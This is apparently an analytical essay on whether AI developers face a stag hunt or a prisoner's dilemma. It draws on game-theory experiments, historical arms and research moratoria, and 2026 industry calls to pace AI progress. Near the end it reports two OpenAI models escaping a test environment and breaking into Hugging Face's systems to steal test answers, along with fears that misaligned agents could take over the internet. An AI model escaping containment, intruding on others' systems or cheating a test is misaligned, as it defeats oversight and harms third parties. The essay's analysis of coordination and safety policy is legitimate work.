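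Devetag and Ortmann conclude from results like these that coordination failure is probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it. They emphasize an experiment by Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio (2000), who gave groups of eight students 75 slightly different stag hunts in a row. By the last ten rounds, students chose the stag about 90% of the time even in the games where the hare was risk dominant. Since the games kept changing, students may have relied on a general principle, choosing what was best for both. Real decisions resemble these varied games more than ten repetitions of an identical one, so the early experiments may understate how well people coordinate.

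### From students to companies

The students in the 1990 experiment could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a session of about two hours. An AI company has far more at stake, and its staff can spend months studying its rivals. It also deals with only a handful of other companies, and does so for years, so it is more like a student with a fixed partner than one in a group of 15.

Other differences make restraint harder for companies. The students knew the payoffs and knew that everyone shared them, whereas a developer has to guess whether its rival's payoffs are those of a stag hunt. The students could also learn from a bad round and try again, but a developer that holds back while its rival builds superintelligence may not get another chance.

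The experiments therefore don't show how likely AI developers are to race. They also provide no evidence for premise 3, because the experimenters chose payoffs that made it true. They do show that people can fail to reach an outcome they all prefer, even when nobody gains by cheating and everybody understands the rules. They also show that failure is more likely when more people have to cooperate, or when people lose more by being let down than they gain by cooperating.

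### Racing without wanting to race

A stag hunt can end in racing as reliably as a prisoner's dilemma, though proponents of the stag hunt argument sometimes take it as good news because no developer needs to give up anything it would rather have. The example of unravelling always ends in racing, and in some experimental sessions nobody was hunting the stag by the end. So we can't tell which game developers are in by observing that they race.

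In a stag hunt, developers race because they doubt one another, so making them surer of one another may be enough to stop the race. This is why Baliga and Sjöström find that talking can help in their model but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Reducing the harm to a developer that holds back while another races would also help. In the worked example, raising S from −30 to −20 would lower the belief threshold from 67% to 50%.

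Jervis gives the example of white residents in 1970s Rhodesia, who might all have been willing to stay if most others did, but nobody wanted to be among the last to leave and get little for their property. A proposed guarantee of fair payment to anyone who left would have made people more likely to stay, because they would no longer have needed to leave before others did. A similar guarantee for AI developers might be a credible arrangement to help a company that had held back catch up if its rival raced ahead.

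## Can promises and costly signals bring about restraint on their own?

If developers race only because they doubt one another, they could try to reassure one another by promising to hold back if the others do. Economists call such promises cheap talk when they cost nothing to make and bind nobody. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that cheap talk should make no difference in most stag hunts, because a player who meant to race would make the same promise as one who meant to hold back.

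### Aumann's objection

In the worked example, a developer that plans to hold back gets 50 if its rival holds back too and −30 if its rival races. A developer that plans to race gets 40 if its rival holds back and −10 if its rival races. Either kind of developer does better when its rival holds back, so either will promise restraint if it thinks the promise might persuade the rival to do so. The rival therefore learns nothing from the promise about what the developer plans to do.

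Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, distinguish two properties that make a promise believable. A promise is "self-committing" if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it, and "self-signaling" if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate has neither property. In a stag hunt it is self-committing, since a developer whose rival holds back gets 50 by holding back too and 40 by racing. But it is usually not self-signaling unless T equals P, in which case a hunter who goes after rabbits gets the same payoff whatever the others do and has no reason to mislead them. AI developers are unlikely to be in that position, because a developer that races alone has no competition for the prize and so gains from its rival's restraint.

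Farrell and Rabin accept Aumann's logic but suspect that cheap talk would "do a good deal" to get the hunters to cooperate. They compare the hunters to two firms that agree to cut output and raise prices. Each firm would like the other to cut output even if it meant to cheat, so by Aumann's reasoning their conversation should be harmless. Antitrust law forbids such conversations anyway, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense support the law.

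Farrell had also suggested that the order of decisions matters. Aumann's objection is compelling if a player decides what to do and then what to say. But a player who speaks first, and expects the listener to believe the promise, does best by keeping it.

### What people do after promising

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both ideas with students in Barcelona. In each of ten rounds, one student in each pair wrote the other a note stating what the sender intended to do, and then both chose. Partners changed between rounds. Some groups instead played without notes, some had senders choose their action before writing, and some played a prisoner's dilemma.

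| Game and order of decisions | Students' choices that were cooperative | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | 35% | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message then action | 91% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, action then message | 47% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message then action | 10% | 2% |

In one of the three stag hunts, which had the same 67% belief threshold as the AI example, messages raised mutual cooperation from 21% to 84%. Reluctance to break their word does not fully explain the students' behavior, because in the prisoner's dilemma 79% of senders promised to cooperate and only about a tenth of those did.

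When senders chose before sending their messages, two of the six groups cooperated almost throughout, two soon stopped almost entirely, and two were still divided at the end. Charness's strictest statistical test could not distinguish these results from play without messages. A company that promises restraint after committing to a large training run is in a similar position to these senders, and its rivals have more reason to doubt it.

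A second experiment was much less encouraging. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997), Clark, Kay and Sefton had students in Manchester announce their intentions to each other by computer. In a stag hunt where T equalled P, messages raised mutual cooperation from 2% to 70%. But where T was larger than P, so that Aumann's objection applied, they raised it only from 5.5% to 18.5%. Pairs in that game agreed to cooperate 130 times, but both players kept the agreement only 32 times. Messages also raised the share of outcomes in which only one player cooperated, from 27% to 47%. Given how the others behaved, a student would have earned most by promising to cooperate and then breaking the promise.

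Charness repeated this game in Barcelona with one-way written notes and got 84% mutual cooperation, so the payoffs alone can't explain the failure in Manchester. He suggests that two simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret, that handwriting may be more convincing than a computer message, or that the two groups of students may have expected different things of each other. But two-way messages worked better than one-way messages in an earlier stag hunt experiment by Cooper and colleagues, where T equalled P. Mutual cooperation was 0% without messages, 53% when one player sent a message and 90% when both did.

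AI developers would have a stronger motive to lie than the students in either experiment. In Charness's stag hunts, a student who meant to play safe gained 10 by misleading a partner, half of what both would have gained by cooperating. In the AI example, a racer gains 50 by misleading a rival, five-sixths of the 60 it would gain if both showed restraint instead of racing.

### Talking to a rival who might always race

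AI developers also can't be sure that their rivals have stag hunt payoffs. This uncertainty is what starts the chain of fear in Baliga and Sjöström's model of an arms race, but Baliga and Sjöström also show that talk can break the chain. In the equilibrium they construct, each government first calls itself a hawk or a dove, and what it says depends on how much it wants to arm:

- Very tough governments, including all those that would arm whatever happened, call themselves doves, hoping to arm against a rival that does not.
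- Fairly tough governments mainly want to do whatever the other side does. They call themselves hawks.
- Peaceable governments call themselves doves and mean it.

If both governments say they are hawks, neither arms, because each now knows that the other will hold back if it holds back too. If one says it is a hawk and the other says it is a dove, both arm. If both say they are doves, the peaceable ones stay unarmed, at the risk that the other is only pretending to be a dove. They can accept this risk because the fairly tough governments, which would have been the next to arm out of fear, have identified themselves as hawks and are no longer part of the chain of fear.

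*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) gives equations that can be used to calculate how much talk helps. Suppose a government's cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a government that is unarmed against an armed rival loses 120. If being the only one armed brings a gain of 1, then 1% of governments would arm whatever the other did. Without talk, both sides always arm, but with talk, both stay unarmed about 63% of the time. This rises to 85% if only 0.1% of governments would always arm, and falls to 43% if 5% would. Above about 8%, the equilibrium in which talk sometimes keeps both sides unarmed no longer exists.

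Talk could therefore prevent many races between developers who are nearly all of the stag hunt kind. But this equilibrium requires them to treat a pair of aggressive announcements as a reason for restraint, which would be a strange convention for AI companies to adopt. There is also always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores what is said. Even when players do listen, a peaceful one will sometimes trust an impostor. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35% of the British one without intending to keep to the agreement.

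### Signals that a racer would not copy

A costly signal won't make a developer's promise more convincing if a developer that plans to race would give up just as much to send it. In the worked example, a stag hunt developer that reassures its rival gains 60, because its payoff rises from −10 (both race) to 50 (both hold back). A developer with prisoner's dilemma payoffs of, say, T = 80, R = 50, P = 20 and S = −10 also gains 60 if it reassures its rival and then races, because its payoff rises from 20 to 80. Both kinds of developer would therefore publicly give up 55 if that would persuade the rival, and neither would give up 65.

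A developer can still reveal its intentions by burning money if its rival already knows that the developer has stag hunt payoffs. Such a developer is sure to get at least −10 if it races and burns nothing. If it burned 55 and then raced, it would get at most −15, so burning 55 makes sense only if it plans to hold back and hopes to get −5. But the prisoner's dilemma developer could burn 55, race against a reassured rival and get 25 instead of 20.

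In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are willing to take more risk for the sake of mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players are. In his model, players signal by showing restraint, first on something less important. As Yoder and Haynes describe the model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), each player has either stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma payoffs and does not know which the other has. They play once, see what the other did, and then play again. The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by a fraction, α.

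Suppose the two kinds of AI developer above play this game, and each thinks there is only a 10% chance that its rival is the stag hunt kind. Each also expects only that kind of rival to hold back in the first round.

- The prisoner's dilemma developer loses 30α by holding back in the first round, whatever its rival does.
- The stag hunt developer gains 10α if its rival also holds back and loses 20α if its rival races. At a 10% chance of the first, it expects to lose 17α.
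- Either developer gains 60 in the second round if its rival is the stag hunt kind and it has reassured that rival. At a 10% chance, this is worth 6.

So holding back in the first round is worthwhile for a stag hunt developer but not for a racer if 17α is less than 6 and 30α is more than 6, which means α must be between 20% and about 35%. Within that range, two stag hunt developers will recognise each other in the first round and hold back in the second, even though each started out 90% sure that the other was a racer. If they had played only the second round, they would have raced, because each needs to be 67% sure that its rival will hold back.

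Holding back proves little if the first step is smaller than this, because racers will take it too, and even a stag hunt developer won't risk a larger one. The first step has to be bigger when initial trust is higher, because a racer then has a better chance of finding someone to exploit in the second round. At 25% trust, α must be at least 50%.

Kydd concluded that players who really want mutual restraint can always find a suitable signal, however little they trust each other at first. Yoder and Haynes tested this on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, at Purdue University. Each participant knew their own payoffs and the chance that their partner had stag hunt payoffs, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. As Kydd predicted, first-round cooperation was a stronger sign that a player had stag hunt payoffs when more was at stake. Players with those payoffs made up under 60%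 of those who cooperated at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs with stag hunt payoffs were also most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

But they cooperated much less often than the theory predicts. When trust was low, 60 to 80% of the pairs in which both players had stag hunt payoffs still failed to cooperate in the second round, even when the first-round stakes had been intermediate. Yoder and Haynes conclude that signals reduce mutual distrust but don't eliminate it. In Kydd's model, too, everyone racing in both rounds is always an equilibrium, although he sets this aside as unrealistic.

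AI developers would also need a first step that doesn't weaken their position for the second. A company that sits out one generation of models may start the next one behind. Yoder and Haynes cite later work, some of it their own, which found that reassurance is harder when the balance of power is shifting, but still possible in theory.

### Reassurance, verification and enforcement

Promises and signals are forms of reassurance, since they are meant to convince a rival that a developer will hold back if the rival does. Verification means finding out whether a developer is holding back. Enforcement means penalties that make racing unattractive even to a developer that would otherwise race.

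Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, similarly distinguish mistrust, which is uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities, from misperception, which is imperfect observation of its actions. Reassurance reduces mistrust, and verification reduces misperception. A third problem, misunderstanding, arises when a player does not know what its rival thinks it saw. In their repeated version of the stag hunt, players who can see each other's mistaken impressions eventually return to cooperation. If those impressions are private, one mistake can lead to permanent conflict, because the player whose move was misread sees only an unexplained attack. Outside evaluators of AI companies would therefore do more good if every company saw the same findings and knew that the others had seen them.

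Giving outsiders access to internal work can both reassure a rival and verify restraint. Suppose a developer that grants access loses secrets worth 10, and its rival will hold back as long as the outsiders find no sign of racing. A stag hunt developer gains by granting access, since 50 − 10 is much better than −10. A prisoner's dilemma developer that granted access and raced anyway would get 80 − 10 if the outsiders missed it, but only 20 − 10 if they caught it early enough for the rival to race too. Access is therefore a better signal than burning money, because a racer that is caught loses the 60 it hoped to gain by deception. If the outsiders would catch it more than half the time, the prisoner's dilemma developer would do better to grant access and actually hold back, for 50 − 10. Its rival could then correctly expect restraint even if it misjudged the developer's preferences.

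In Baliga and Sjöström's model of arms inspections, refusing access can suggest that a state is armed. If its neighbour is known to attack only out of fear, an unarmed state would want to let inspectors in. Likewise, if AI companies race only out of fear, a company that is holding back should want outsiders to confirm it. Refusal would be weaker evidence of racing if access exposed valuable trade secrets, since an honest company might also refuse. Inspections can also cause a war in the model, because a state that might face either a frightened enemy or a greedy one may be safest if neither can tell whether it is armed.

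What developers need for restraint therefore depends on which game they are playing. If everyone knows it is a stag hunt, reassurance is enough in principle, and the experiments suggest that talk alone sometimes provides it. If some developers might have prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the others need costly signals or verification to tell whom they can trust. If all of them have such payoffs, reassurance is useless, because describing their preferences truthfully would confirm their rivals' fears. Verification can still help if rivals can respond to cheating in time, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. If they can't, someone has to penalise racing.

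### Pledges with penalties

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled two AI teams racing for a prize over many rounds. Before the race, both teams can sign a pledge to work safely. Some teams keep the pledge, others sign it and cheat, and others refuse to sign. A team that works unsafely moves faster and beats a safe one, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Over time, teams copy the strategies that have earned the most.

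The pledge protects honest teams from those that openly refuse to sign, because an honest team can respond to a refusal by working unsafely too. It does not protect them from cheats, who sign and then break the pledge. Han and colleagues found that pledges work only when the other team or an outside institution punishes those who break them, which in their model slows the cheat down. Where safety was worth having, combining pledges with this punishment produced more of it than punishing all unsafe work did. It also left teams free to take risks openly, which is useful if the danger is low enough for everyone to benefit from speed.

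The need for punishment follows largely from the payoffs. Let 1 be the average value per round of winning the whole prize at the safe speed. If we ignore the small costs and earnings of each round, mutual safety is worth 1/2 to each team. If *p* is the chance of avoiding disaster and unsafe work is *s* times as fast as safe work, racing alone is worth *ps*, mutual racing is worth *ps*/2 to each team, and working safely against a racer is worth nothing. With *s* = 1.5, the game depends on the risk as follows.

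| Chance of disaster | Game |
|---|---|
| Below 33% | Deadlock (both prefer mutual racing) |
| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 67% to 78% | Stag hunt in which racing is risk dominant |
| Above 78% | Stag hunt in which safety is risk dominant |

The risk has to be very high before the game becomes a stag hunt, because a racer that causes a disaster loses only the prize and its rival is unharmed. If both teams also lost ten times the value of the prize in a disaster, the game would become a stag hunt at a risk of about 6%. The model therefore applies mainly to dangers like a failed product, and less to catastrophes that would ruin everyone.

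Han and colleagues were most concerned with the middle two rows of the table, where teams end up racing although they would all be better off working safely. The first is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a cheat earns more than an honest team, so cheating spreads. The second is a stag hunt, in which a team would rather keep the pledge if it were sure its partner would. But teams that copy successful teams tend to end up with the risk-dominant choice, and a free pledge doesn't change the payoffs between honest teams and cheats. This is close to Aumann's objection, except that teams imitate instead of reasoning.

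Farrell and Rabin suggest a solution when they note that an invitation to collude would be self-signaling if cheating left a firm sufficiently worse off than if the two had never cooperated. In the AI example, the prisoner's dilemma developer gains 60 by making a false promise and the stag hunt developer gains 50. If breaking a promise carried a penalty above 60, no developer that planned to race would make one. A penalty of just over 30 would be enough to make the prisoner's dilemma developer keep a promise it had already made, since racing would then be worth less to it than holding back, whatever its rival did.

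## Has restraint between rivals held without enforcement before?

Rivals have sometimes held back from a dangerous technology with no outside authority to punish cheating. Four cases involving nuclear weapons, biological weapons and genetic engineering give some idea of how long such restraint can last and what ends it.

| Case | Gain from going ahead alone | Could others see a breach? | Penalty | Outcome |
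|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Better warheads | Yes in the atmosphere, not always underground | Blame abroad, and tests by the other side | Held for 34 months, then the Soviet Union openly resumed |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A secret arsenal | No | A complaint to the UN Security Council | The Soviet Union broke it from the start |
| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Little, since many of the weapons were obsolete | Only partly | None | Both sides made large cuts |
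| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Being first with a discovery | Yes, on publication | Colleagues' disapproval | No known breach in seven months |

### The nuclear test moratorium

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and public fear of fallout grew. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing unilaterally (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). President Eisenhower thought a halt would improve his country's image. His science advisers also saw a military benefit because, according to a declassified account put online by the human rights group ICAAD, they expected a halt to preserve an American technical lead that "could not otherwise be maintained". In August Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. All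 three countries then fitted in more tests before the deadline.

The Soviet Union kept testing until 3 November. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said that this freed the United States from its offer, but that it would not test "for the time being" and hoped the Soviet Union would also stop. The Soviet tests stopped. If Eisenhower had responded to the first sign of cheating by resuming tests, the moratorium would have ended within days.

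The promises that followed were weak. The Press' *Atom Tests* (1959) reported that the Soviet government pledged in August 1959 not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. Eisenhower extended the American suspension by two months, overruling the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, according to Time. When the extension ran out that December, his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) declared that the United States was free to test again and promised only to announce any resumption in advance. Neither country tested for another 20 months.

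Each side could be fairly sure of detecting an atmospheric test, but underground tests were harder to detect. In 1958, experts from both sides estimated that 170 control posts would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Their governments never agreed on inspections, and nobody built the network. In July 1961, a panel chaired by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told President Kennedy that the United States did not know whether the Soviet Union had tested in secret. Its *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, published later by the U.S. State Department, added that underground tests might have left American intelligence with no evidence.

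This doubt weakened American restraint, although nobody had found a breach. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, wrote in a letter that underground testing should resume as soon as it was politically expedient. A Gallup poll that July found two-to-one public support for testing, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. In August Kennedy told his advisers that "we should clearly resume testing fairly soon", according to the *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*. One adviser wanted to wait until 1962 because of the political trouble that resuming would cause at the United Nations.

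The two sides had also never settled what counted as a test. From January 1960, scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, carried out 35 unannounced experiments to find out whether an accident could set off a nuclear explosion. They detonated conventional explosives around small amounts of uranium or plutonium (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987, *Hydronuclear Experiments*). The largest nuclear energy release equalled that of four-tenths of a pound of explosive, and the US government ruled that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test". That was reasonable, but Soviet officials might have disagreed if they had found out.

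### Why the Soviet Union resumed

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and two days later it did. The foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), an official American history, counts 45 explosions in 65 days, while the JFK Library gives 31 in three months. Either number would have required long preparation, which the Soviet Union carried out while it was still negotiating. The United States, which had dismantled much of its testing equipment, resumed underground tests within about two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until the following spring. The Soviet Union therefore gained a head start even though the United States saw the breach at once.

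Fear that the Americans were about to resume testing does not seem to have caused the breach, judging by the U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), from that September. American intelligence analysts thought that early in the year Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume soon, which would have let the Soviet Union test while the Americans took the blame. By July or August this looked less likely, so the Soviet Union had to decide whether to go first. The analysts thought it did so because its military wanted tests, perhaps most urgently for missile defence, and because Khrushchev wanted to look strong in the crisis over Berlin. Andrei Sakharov, who designed Soviet bombs, objected that new tests would bring little technical benefit and would damage international security, according to the American Institute of Physics'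 *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*.

The analysts were inferring a rival's motives from outside and may have underestimated the role of fear, since Kennedy was moving towards resuming tests. France, an American ally outside the moratorium, had also begun testing by then, and the Soviet pledge had been conditional on restraint by "the Western Powers".

But the Panofsky panel's forecasts suggest that reassurance would not have been enough. If neither side tested, the United States would stay ahead for some time. If both tested, they would soon reach about the same level. If only the Soviet Union tested, in secret, it could take the lead after three or four years of extensive testing. Judged by warheads alone, the Soviet Union was therefore better off if both sides tested than if neither did, as in the game Deadlock. Soviet leaders may have known this since 1958. According to Time's *The Atom Nuclear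 Tests Stop*, some Western experts thought that talks with American scientists that summer had shown the Soviet Union how far behind it was, as the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told reporters. Even if Soviet leaders had trusted the United States not to test, they would have expected to stay behind if they held back too.

The rivals must have cared about more than warheads, or they would not have held back from testing for 34 months. World opinion probably helped, since whoever tested first would take the blame. The analysts thought the Soviet Union timed its announcement that it would resume testing to come just before a conference of neutral countries in Belgrade, which was likely to condemn testing. Blame is a mild penalty, but because of it the moratorium was not quite a case of restraint without enforcement.

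The breach made later promises harder to believe. Kennedy said that if the Soviet Union fooled the United States a second time, the United States would be to blame, and by October the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Glenn Seaborg, opposed any new moratorium without controls. In 1963 the three powers signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It still allowed underground tests, which had caused the dispute over inspections, and these became routine.

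### The Biological Weapons Convention

The United States announced in November 1969 that it would end its offensive biological weapons programme, and it destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain proposed a treaty that would ban research on such weapons and allow on-site verification. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland. Under the treaty, a country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

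According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 just as it began a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme, which continued at least into the 1990s. It ran part of the programme through a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from former staff, some of whom defected.

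The Soviet Union may have cheated out of fear as well as temptation. It could build an arsenal that its rival had given up, with little chance of getting caught. But Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for a history of the programme, also found evidence of fear. Soviet officials appear to have increased anthrax production because they wrongly believed that the United States was doing the same, as the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reported. If so, they were partly racing against an American programme that no longer existed. Inspections might then have both exposed Soviet cheating and shown Soviet officials that the Americans were not cheating.

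Fear is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The evidence for it concerns anthrax, but the Soviet programme went back to the 1920s and outlasted the American one by two decades. The Soviet government's statements are also a poor guide to what its leaders believed. Leitenberg's testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) describes decades of fabricated Soviet accusations, starting in 1949, that the United States had used biological weapons.

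### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw many of its tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons for use on the battlefield or at sea. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev telephoned him to offer matching Soviet cuts. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. Bush was taking up ideas that Gorbachev had proposed years earlier, according to the National Security Archive's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016).

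That November, the CIA estimated that Gorbachev would destroy almost 75% of Soviet tactical warheads if he carried out his pledges, but it doubted he could. The Center for History and New Media reproduces part of the CIA's assessment. The Soviet Union broke up the next month, and Russia inherited the pledges. Without inspections, outsiders could not confirm how many warheads Russia destroyed.

Bush had given up little that his military wanted. A Joint Staff study had found nuclear artillery shells expensive, prone to trouble and largely obsolete because conventional weapons had become so accurate, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Some officials, including Paul Wolfowitz at the Pentagon, still objected. But a failed coup against Gorbachev in August had made Washington worry more about who controlled the Soviet weapons than about an attack, as the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to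 Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* reported at the time.

Bush announced the withdrawals before Gorbachev had promised anything, so for at least some of these weapons, restraint was probably his best choice whatever the Soviet Union did. If so, he was playing Harmony and did not need reassurance. His move may have made it easier for Gorbachev to follow, and it led to cuts far faster than years of test ban talks had. But giving up obsolete weapons shows little about whether a government would give up weapons it values.

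### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how some feared that these experiments might let cancer-causing or drug-resistance genes cross between species and escape from the laboratory. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to pause until an international conference had assessed the hazards. The request covered only the most dangerous experiments, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and worked out guidelines for resuming the research.

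The pause was voluntary and, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, "universally observed". This is probably the closest of the four cases to a stag hunt that ended well. A laboratory that stopped alone risked losing a discovery to a competitor, but if every laboratory stopped, each lost only a few months. An accident might also have harmed the researchers first.

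A laboratory would have gained little by cheating. Scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it, and publication would have exposed the breach to the colleagues who review their papers and grant applications. Because publication is what would have exposed a breach, it is hard to rule out unpublished experiments. The pause was also short, narrow and due to end with a particular meeting, so taking part required much less trust than an open-ended halt would have.

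### Temptation, fear and visibility

Restraint held in 1974 and 1991, when going ahead alone offered little. It failed when at least one side saw a large military advantage in going ahead. This fits the idea that rivals can trust each other when cheating gains them little. But the test moratorium shows that making cheating visible is not always enough, because the Soviet Union broke the moratorium openly and accepted that the United States would test too. The prospect of a matching response deters a party only if it prefers mutual restraint to both sides going ahead.

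The biological weapons case is harder to classify, because a government would have expanded production whether it wanted a secret arsenal or feared that a rival had one. Better verification would probably have helped either way, by making cheating riskier or by giving governments less reason to fear that rivals were cheating.

Of the two successes, only the DNA pause plausibly depended on mutual reassurance, since Bush might have withdrawn many of the weapons anyway. We also can't estimate how often such efforts succeed from four well-known cases, because the cases historians remember may not be typical.

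### How AI companies differ

Unlike a government testing nuclear weapons, an AI company earns money from what it develops, so it can lose revenue and investors by holding back, even if its rivals never threaten it. The biologists faced some commercial pressure because early gene-cloning work attracted entrepreneurs, but the field's first major company, Genentech, was founded in 1976, after the pause had ended.

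AI companies also have less time than Kennedy did to decide whether they can trust their rivals. The Panofsky panel told him that a reasonable delay in deciding whether to test would not be critical, and it thought the Soviet Union would need years of secret tests to take the lead. So he could wait for better evidence. AI companies release new models every few months, so a rival could pull ahead before that evidence arrived.

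An AI company can conceal its work more easily than a government can conceal bomb tests in the atmosphere. Outsiders can see a large data centre, but they can't easily tell whether it is training a new model or serving customers, much as Biopreparat's civilian role helped to hide its military work. AI researchers can change jobs or talk to journalists far more freely than Soviet scientists could, so a company would find it much harder to keep the secret for 20 years, but it might need only a few months.

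One reason to be more hopeful about AI is that racing endangers the decision-makers themselves. Khrushchev had no reason to think that resuming nuclear tests unilaterally would probably kill him, but a developer who expects human extinction if it races while others hold back has a strong selfish reason not to race. The biologists came closest to this position, though they feared a laboratory accident rather than human extinction.

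## What do AI leaders' offers to slow down show about their preferences?

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed some kind of slowdown, usually on condition that others joined in. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely make most of these offers, because it prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. Most of the offers therefore do little to support premise 3, even though they seem to come from people who would hold back if their rivals did.

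### The offers from 2018 to 2026

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI offered to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

In January 2026 Amodei argued in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, concluded that Amodei had in effect affirmed his commitment to racing. At Davos that month, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it, and he said he thought so.

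Anthropic made a similar offer on 4 June. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, wrote that they expected Anthropic to "slow down or temporarily pause" if it could verify that the other leading developers had done so too. Well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and they would need rules on what started a pause, what ended it and who settled disputes. One lab could pause alone immediately, but Favaro and Clark thought this would mostly change who was in the lead. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that the company was urging an industry-wide pause, but Anthropic had asked for the option of one. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* was closer to the text in reporting that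 companies should be ready to slow down.

The employees' statement "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier, and wanted an international effort to develop them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

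akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories that day, when it had 1,134 entries. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and that he had discussed the "need" to pace AI with White House officials, as Axios reported.

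On 12 September, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up the development of more AI, he wrote, and the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him that a more capable group of misaligned AI agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet. Amodei proposed three steps:

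1. Every leading company gives embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Leading companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever others did. The other two required other companies and governments to take part.

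### Who agreed to what

Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. His reply, quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026), gave no speed, date or condition for slowing down. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards and said OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

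Musk wrote only "Dario is right", without saying which steps he supported or promising to take any. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, counted him among three chief executives calling for a global slowdown, which goes further than what he wrote. Musk had signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, and he announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

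Goertzel (2026) says in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Hassabis supported the essay more cautiously. Goertzel, who has worked on AGI since before the field had that name, objected to Amodei's proposal. He called it "dubious" and analysed it as a conflict between individual and group selection, where what helps one competitor differs from what helps the whole group.

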